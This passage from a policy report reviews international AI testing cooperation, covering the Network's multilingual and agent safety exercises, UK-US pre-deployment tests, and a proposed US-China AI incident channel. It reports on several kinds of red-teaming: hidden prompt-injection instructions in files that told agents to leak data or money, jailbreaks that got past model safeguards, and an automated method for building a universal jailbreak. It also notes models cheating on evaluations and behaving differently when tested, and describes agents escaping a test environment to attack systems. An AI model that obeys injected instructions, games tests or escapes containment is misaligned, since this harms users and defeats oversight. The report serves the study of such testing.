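2. They translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Machines did part of the work and native speakers checked it. Some languages got only part of the set, but the total still came to more than 6,000 new prompts.
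3. Singapore's team adjusted the settings in trial runs and then put all the prompts to both models. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.
4. A third model graded every answer as acceptable or not, and noted whether it was a refusal. People fluent in each language then graded the same answers, and where they disagreed with the machine, the human grade counted.
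5. Singapore's team compared the results across languages, and each institute explained what it had noticed in the languages it had graded.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which was which. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, though every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, the models unexpectedly did worse in English than in several other languages.

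The machine grader disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. Most often it missed answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and recommended consulting a lawyer. The machine grader accepted this as factual, with a suitable warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

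Canada's team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts written to test malicious use were no longer malicious in that setting, a problem that better translation could not solve. Two institutes may therefore disagree about whether an answer is harmful because their countries' laws differ, even if they share code.

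The results are only indicative. They come from a single run per language, most languages had few graders, and the two modest-sized models tested cannot represent the whole industry.

### Testing agents

The members published the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. The same nine members took part, again without the United States, although its officials attended the meeting and the hacking tests used American code. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise as the largest the Network had run. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

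The institutes prepared 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. There were also harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, for example by emailing the wrong person of the same name. All the tools were simulated.

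Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that the larger of the two agents passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Across languages, the larger agent's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% and the smaller one's from 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the conversational tests, but an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the larger agent's failure rate of about 54% does not measure how often it did harm.

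Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. With innocent users, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even when there was a hidden instruction. Canada's team concluded that the agents were worse at following the malicious instruction in Farsi, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Machine graders did worse here than when grading conversations. The two that the institutes tried disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were too lenient in most languages.

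In the cybersecurity part, the British, EU and Australian teams gave two other models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit for each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The exception was "temperature", which sets how random a model's output is. One model did worse as temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the list of key findings.

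The teams also found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

Many of the errors the institutes found in the three exercises made models look less capable or less dangerous than they were. Short answer limits, plain prompts and broken files hid abilities the models had, and lenient graders missed unsafe behaviour. Some errors had the opposite effect, as when clumsy agents failed safety tests for technical reasons. Governments still have good reason to check how testers reached a reassuring result.

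### What the members agree on

Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, when they adopted the new name and Britain became coordinator. On 13 February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they begin
- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work
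- set up the test to suit its purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

Most of this is ordinary good science, but some points clearly reflect the exercises. The third covers the choice that made the three teams' reading scores differ, and the whole second exercise was about the last point.

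Members had still not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an explicit theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. They also had not agreed on what to put first when money and staff are short, how much to publish when the details could help criminals, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

The institutes returned to these questions in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers by three institutes. Singapore's covers testing complete systems, and France's recommends starting with quick, light tests and going deeper only if the result could change a decision. Canada's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), favours openness by default, with exceptions for material such as questions about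 biological weapons, jailbreaking methods, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

At the time of the meeting, the Network published its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), under the initials of its new title, NAAIMES. The document is for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and it is much more specific than the February list. On elicitation, for example, it warns that testers who keep rewording their prompts until the score goes up may end up with prompts that work only on those particular questions. It therefore advises them to divide the questions into three groups: a handful for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% kept unseen until the final test. It also warns that models may cheat, such as by looking up answers online, and may behave differently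 when they can tell they are being tested.

The document covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. These omitted tests are the most relevant to the severe risks that ministers described at Seoul in 2024. Uplift studies can test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, and whether a model would escape human oversight depends on how it behaves as an agent. Members have said they will work on testing agents next.

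### What the Network cannot do

The Network has no power over companies, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or require a developer to fix a fault. Anybody could download the models named in the first two exercises, so the institutes didn't need any company's permission. Individual members do get access to unreleased models, but under their own agreements with developers.

Members also have no duty to tell each other what they find. The mission statement mentions only "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". If the British institute discovered a serious weakness in an unreleased model, it could withhold that from some or all other members without breaking any promise, and its agreement with the developer might require it to. The Canadian paper proposes that evaluators could send jailbreaking methods securely to trusted bodies such as the Network's members.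 That would be useful, but it is one institute's suggestion.

Neither China nor India is a member, although both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence". The members can test any Chinese model that its developer makes available for download, and they have tested other models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu. But they have no way to compare results with the Chinese government or to learn about Chinese models before release. The Network therefore falls well short of the word "encompasses" in the Declaration. It comes closer to "complements", because it supplies practical knowledge of how to make two countries' test results comparable, which the summits never produced.

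### Does the new name mark a retreat?

Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporters at the regulatory news service MLex, saw a draft document that explained the removal of "safety" as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government's official announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also presents the change as a re-focus and discusses public trust and AI adoption without mentioning risks.

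The network's changing priorities, as well as its name, support the case for a retreat. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "suggest solutions", and they agreed to build a shared scientific basis for risk assessment. By February 2026 they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all. The July guidance is meant to support "confident adoption", and one of its examples is a company choosing how strictly its software should filter job applicants. That is a legitimate use of testing, but it doesn't address the catastrophic harm that worried governments at Bletchley.

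The main argument for the narrow remit is that it probably kept the United States in the Network. The US government refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, yet ten months later CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Given these aims, the administration would probably have left a body that issued warnings about AI risk or recommended regulation, and the Network would have lost the country where most of the leading developers are based. However, no published evidence shows that the United States threatened to leave, so this remains a plausible guess.

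The Network's measurement work can also influence developers and regulators in ways that its requests could not. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, used the results of the second exercise in a 2026 briefing on attacks in several languages. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers' evaluations must be valid and reproducible. If the AI Office interprets those words as the Network does, the Network's non-binding advice could affect how the Office applies the law.

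The change of name altered the Network's stated purpose more than its daily work. The 2024 pilot, run under the old name, used school mathematics, and the reports on the later exercises also emphasized method over results. The members have given up, or at least set aside, the aim of reaching a common view of the dangers. This may well have been worthwhile to keep the United States in the Network, since comparable tests are useful to governments with very different policies. But although the ten members now have better ways to measure a model, they have no joint process for deciding when a result is alarming.

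## Agreements between allies, beginning with the UK-US memorandum

On 1 April 2024, more than seven months before the Network first met, two of its future members, Britain and the United States, agreed to test AI models together. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their countries' AI safety institutes. Britain later made similar agreements with Canada and Singapore. Two allies can work with material that seldom reaches a group of ten, such as unreleased models, but one ally can also cut the other off, as happened to Britain in 2026.

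### What the two institutes promised

Britain published a summary of the memorandum, not the text itself. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical safety research
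- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities"

Only the joint test is specific enough for an outsider to check. A single meeting could count as "exploring" exchanges. The promise to share information is the broadest, but it applies only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts probably limits sharing the most, because it leaves developers' confidentiality terms in force.

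The two governments also planned to form similar partnerships with other countries and to work with them on standards for safety testing.

The words "intend to" mark the memorandum as non-binding. Donelan informed Parliament of it in a written statement on 16 April, about two weeks after the signing (UK Parliament, 2024). By then the partnership was under way, since the US Department of Commerce had announced that it would take effect immediately.

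### Testing two models before release

In late 2024 the institutes went beyond the promised test of a public model and tested two unreleased ones, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). Each company gave them access for a limited period and received their findings before releasing its model.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. The o1 tests, described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, left out safeguards. The teams ran "separate but complementary" tests, with the Americans relying more on public sets of tasks and the British more on tasks they had written themselves. This was mostly a division of labour, which gave broader coverage but,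 unlike the Network's pilot that same autumn, did not check one team's results against the other's.

The main scores are below. The figure in brackets is the best score among the older models that the teams used for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice" level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
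| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In the third row, 0% means that the AI made no improvement and 100% means that it matched the best improvement by humans.

Sonnet did slightly better than its predecessors on most of these tests. OpenAI's o1 mostly matched the older models or did worse, but it solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the others could. It had trouble using software tools, and the testers had to adapt their set-up to help it recover from errors. A version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

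In biology, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of the American team's multiple-choice questions. When the team gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. Both teams bypassed its safeguards without much difficulty. The American team used publicly known jailbreaks, and the British team used both public and private ones.

NIST called the findings preliminary and warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Another reason for caution is that the comparison scores changed between rounds. The o1 round used the same four older models as the Sonnet round, including the upgraded Sonnet, yet their best score rose from 36% to 46% on the British hacking tasks and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks. Some of these shifts are larger than the gaps between models in the table. The teams may have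 changed their set-up or their tasks between rounds.

### What the institutes published

NIST's technical report on Sonnet (2024) has an appendix containing the instructions that the American team gave its automated grader. A second NIST report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), covers o1. The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models, so the published biology results come only from the American team.

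The public also had to wait for overviews of the tests, which appeared four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's own safety report, mentions the two institutes' tests but describes them as "not included in this report". First-day users of o1 could therefore learn that two governments had tested it, but not what they had found. NIST's overviews mention no change that either company made in response.

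### The partnership after 2025

The two institutes went on working together after changing their names in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how their teams attacked the filters that stop its models from answering dangerous requests. The testers built a system that improved an attack step by step and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a "universal" one, which works on many different requests. They also questioned the company's evidence that its defences were adequate. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is more credible because the company admits to weaknesses in its product.

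On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed a much wider memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The last of the eight items in its AI section covers the institutes. Their "shared mission" is now "to promote secure AI innovation" by working on measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) states that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership.

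The new clause is firmer on staff exchanges than the 2024 memorandum, in which the two countries promised only to explore them. It does not mention joint tests or general information sharing. The deal uses the word "safety" only in connection with nuclear energy.

The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, states expressly that it creates no legally binding obligations. It commits neither side to spend money, and either can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. More unusually, its plan for measuring AI models depends on talks about tariffs, because the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal.

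Those talks soon went badly, and the American government suspended the technology deal in December 2025. The two sides disagreed about British limits on American farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, wrote that, according to the Financial Times, talks had restarted by February 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, reported that in August the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff". In late October Kirkwood still described the deal as only partly revived. Companies had also abandoned some of the £31 billion of investments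 they announced alongside it.

The suspension probably did limited damage to the institutes' work. The two governments had specified that the deal would not affect their existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum did not depend on it. But any joint work that relies on the newer deal now has to wait until the governments settle matters unrelated to AI testing.

### Britain loses early access for a while

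A more direct setback came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

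Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, and said it was working with the American government to expand access. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the news the second blow to the institute that month.

The White House's stated reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, was that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in software that a government relies on. A senior official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said the practice was already policy for every new frontier model. Two months earlier, Constantin's *The White House is now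 deciding who gets access* (2026) had reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor the White House had commented by then.

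The 2024 memorandum was little help to Britain in this dispute. It covers what the institutes share with each other, but the British institute's access to new models came from voluntary arrangements with the companies. The American government could interrupt that access with a request, and it had not promised Britain that it wouldn't.

### Agreements with other allies

Britain reached agreements with Canada in May 2024 and with Singapore in November 2024. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a defence partnership on AI, described in Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The table lists these alongside the two memorandums above.

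| Agreement | Who carries it out | Main undertakings |
|---|---|---|
| UK-US memorandum, April 2024 | The two AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods, at least one joint test, research, information sharing; explore staff exchanges |
| UK-Canada partnership, May 2024 | The two AI safety institutes | Share testing expertise, enable secondments of staff, find subjects for joint research |
| UK-Singapore memorandum of cooperation, November 2024 | The two AI safety institutes | Joint research; work towards shared policies, standards and guidance |
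| Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 (clause on institutes) | The two renamed institutes | Measurement and standards, understanding of advanced models, staff exchanges |
| UK-US defence partnership, September 2026 | A British defence ministry taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office | AI and autonomous systems that work together; protection of critical infrastructure |

The three agreements from 2024 have similar aims but offer Britain different things. Most of the leading developers are American, so the partnership with the United States is the most likely to involve unreleased models. Canada had announced its institute but not yet opened it when it made its agreement, so the agreement was partly a plan. Singapore's agreement goes furthest towards common policy. All four countries later joined the Network, where they could do much of the same work together, though secondments are easier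 to arrange between two employers.

More such agreements may follow. Martuscelli (2026) reports in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* that Peter Kyle, then Britain's business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the European Union similar to the American one. If it were also linked to trade, it could stall in the same way.

### How Britain learned of the cryptography flaws

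In 2024, cryptography puzzles were the one area where o1 clearly stood out from older models. Two years later, far stronger models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

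The public learned of this in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The new American standards for it do not share the disclosed weaknesses.

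A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and would not identify the algorithms. He said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". Two days later, the companies disclosed who had made it.

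Britain almost certainly did not need an AI agreement to get this warning, which seems to have come in December 2026 through an older intelligence partnership with the United States. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which exchanges secrets with its American counterpart, the NSA, under an agreement dating from 1946. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined the arrangement, now known as the Five Eyes. The arrangement already had what such a warning requires, including staff with security clearance, protected communications and rules on who may see what. The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* reported in 2024 that the two governments had modelled their AI partnership on cooperation between GCHQ and the NSA.

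The Five Eyes also give public advice about AI. On 22 June 2026 their cyber agencies issued a joint statement, published by the NSA, calling for swift action because AI was rapidly changing the risks. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within a year and did not specifically cite classified sources.

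An AI testing partnership could still help in a case like this by estimating how long a flaw will stay secret. An intelligence agency can pass on the details of the flaw, but institutes that regularly test models from several developers are well placed to estimate which other models could find it, and how soon. The companies themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". There is no public sign that either institute made such an estimate here, though the work might well be classified.

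### What two governments can share and what outsiders lose

A company that shows an unreleased model to a government risks leaks of its trade secrets, including the weak points in its safeguards. Each additional recipient increases that risk and needs the company's consent. A developer might accept two institutes whose staff it knows but refuse to let all ten members of the Network see the same results, especially because one of them, the EU's AI Office, can fine it. This probably helps explain why the joint tests of unreleased models involved two governments rather than the whole Network.

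Classified findings are harder still to share widely. Intelligence agencies normally forbid recipients to pass material on without the originator's consent, and some of the Network's members are research bodies that may have few people cleared to read it. The American institute could draw on NSA experts when it tested o1's hacking capabilities. If their advice included secret methods, Britain might receive them, but a group with a university institute among its members probably would not.

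This secrecy has a clear justification in the cryptography case, because publishing a working attack on encryption still in use would help criminals and hostile states before defenders could replace that encryption. That same week, Anthropic did publish a finding about a theoretical weakness in lattice cryptography, one of the newer kinds. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the American government, and judged that they had no practical consequences for current systems. Outside experts can check that work but not the more urgent findings, because the two companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

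People outside the circle therefore have to make expensive decisions with little information. The NSA's guidance lists several encryption methods for operators of sensitive networks to remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but does not identify any of them as broken. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya cannot tell from it which systems to replace first. The deadlines do not make this clearer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to move their systems by mid-2027, while the NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems. The companies may just be able to move faster, but outsiders cannot tell whether they also know of a reason to hurry.

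Brazil and Kenya both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya belongs to the Network, but neither endorsement nor membership entitled them to a private warning. Some governments outside the Five Eyes may have received one through other channels, though the public record shows only that the United States warned Britain.

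## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Developers in the United States and China make nearly all the most capable AI models, and both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But China is not a member of the Network, and the two countries have no arrangement like the Five Eyes for passing on private warnings. If one government learned that a model was causing harm in the other country, it would have to contact the other government directly. In September 2026 they agreed to create an incident channel for this purpose, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

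### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. By their separate accounts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised way to manage risks, while Chinese officials saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks.

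The main result came in November 2024 in Lima, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle with no means of verification, and it did not cover other military uses of AI, such as choosing targets for conventional weapons.

Direct talks on AI safety then stopped. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze that President Donald Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026 seemed likely to end. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on talks between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

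### The proposal in New York

Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led their countries' delegations at talks in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. They met mainly to discuss trade but "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism.

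Bessent proposed an alert system through which each government would warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover US chip export controls and that China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

Putting economic officials in charge helps because Bessent and He have their leaders' confidence and meet often; this was the eighth round of their trade consultations. But it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, which had already led the American government to suspend its technology deal with Britain. Leaving out chip controls reduces that danger a little, because neither side can so easily withhold safety warnings to get a better deal on chips. Neither man's office tests AI models, so both would need technical agencies to interpret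 a warning.

### Two texts for one agreement

At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Each government then published its own statement of what they had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, each three sentences long.

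| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreement to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one "for AI incidents" |

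"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses humans at almost everything. Under that definition, the American text would exclude a fairly ordinary system that shut down a port by mistake, while the Chinese text would include it. The White House almost certainly did not intend this, since it treats "super intelligence" and "AI" as synonyms. A shared definition would still be useful if the two sides disagreed about whether one of them should have given a warning.

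The dates also differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as the first. Bessent later came closer to the Chinese version on whether the dialogue already existed. In November, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), he described the two countries as still establishing it.

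Neither text defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel or names an agency to run it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The governments agreed to establish a channel but did not promise to use it. Because the texts are separate press documents with no common signature, they are weak evidence that the governments meant to bind themselves legally.

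Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments did not explain how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. If software steered one country's military drone into the other's airspace, officials could reasonably use either channel, or each could assume that someone else was handling it.

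### What happened in November

Bessent set out his expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November, which the Treasury released the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (news agency report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods would give China some of what the Network's members already get from one another.

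Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes the interview and reports that the American government had tightened restrictions on chip sales to China three days earlier.

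The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" may be a weaker standard than "control". For example, an officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets an hour is involved in each decision but has little control over it. The exact wording therefore matters, and Bessent may not have given it in an interview.

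There appears to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue in November, or of a working channel by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The governments set no deadline for the channel, so it is not late. The leaders' next planned meeting is at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What a working channel needs

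Suppose AI agents that an American company is testing escape their test environment and start breaking into a Chinese bank. There is a precedent, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Engineers at the bank would see an attack coming from American computers, and Chinese officials might well suspect the American government and order a counterattack. A text from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for "intentional escalation". A quick message from Washington that the attack was an accident, with the addresses of the computers involved, could prevent this mistake and help the bank defend itself.

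Each government would first have to name an office to receive the message, with staff on duty at all hours, people who can read the other side's language, and the authority to wake a minister. It would also need a way to confirm that a message was real, since a forged warning could cause the panic that the channel is meant to prevent. The American office could pass on only what it knew, so the company would have to notice the escape and report it promptly.

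Officials would also need a threshold for giving notice. If they set it too low, staff would drown in reports of minor faults, and if they set it too high, the line would stay silent until it was too late. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes to cover:

- misuse by people who do not work for a state
- malfunctions
- loss of control
- theft by third parties
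- unintended effects across borders

The proposal leaves clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, which makes sense because no government will report its own espionage. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, when a warning would be most useful, investigators often cannot tell a criminal from a spy or an accident. Letting officials send a notice before they know the cause would probably be better. The American idea of reporting threats to national security has a different weakness because it lets each government decide for itself what threatens the other.

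Researchers from the two countries have already worked on some of the vocabulary. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 participants discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, compared responses to specific scenarios, and tried to understand each other's terms for "loss of control". Officials could use such tiers to set a threshold, for example by requiring notice of anything in the top two.

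A time limit matters because a late warning can be worthless. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until instruments in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Within months, governments negotiated a convention that requires states to report such accidents "forthwith" if the radiation could affect another country. The United States and China both belong to it. AI agents can spread through computer networks in minutes, so an equivalent rule for AI might set a deadline of an hour or two for a brief alert, with a fuller report later. The provisional recommendations call for a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, so any deadline would be only a shared expectation. The two governments may not accept anything stronger, but a government embarrassed by an accident could easily delay its warning.

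The last requirement is to protect the information in a warning. A description of how the agents escaped would also reveal a hole in an American company's defences. A Chinese agency could exploit it, or the Chinese government could publish the message to embarrass the sender. The two sides could agree to use reports only to contain the incident and not to treat them as admissions of fault, but neither could check that the other was complying. The safest message would therefore give symptoms and addresses but leave out how the agents escaped.

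For the same reason, the channel would work better for accidents in progress than for security flaws that are still secret. The United States told Britain about the cryptography flaws that AI companies found in 2026, but there is no public sign that it told China. An early warning would have helped Chinese banks, but it might also have helped Chinese intelligence agencies break into systems that Americans had not yet fixed.

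### Lessons from military hotlines

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the proposed channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual hotline between Washington and Moscow began in 1963 as a pair of teleprinter links, a year after messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages of literature, to make sure it would work when needed.

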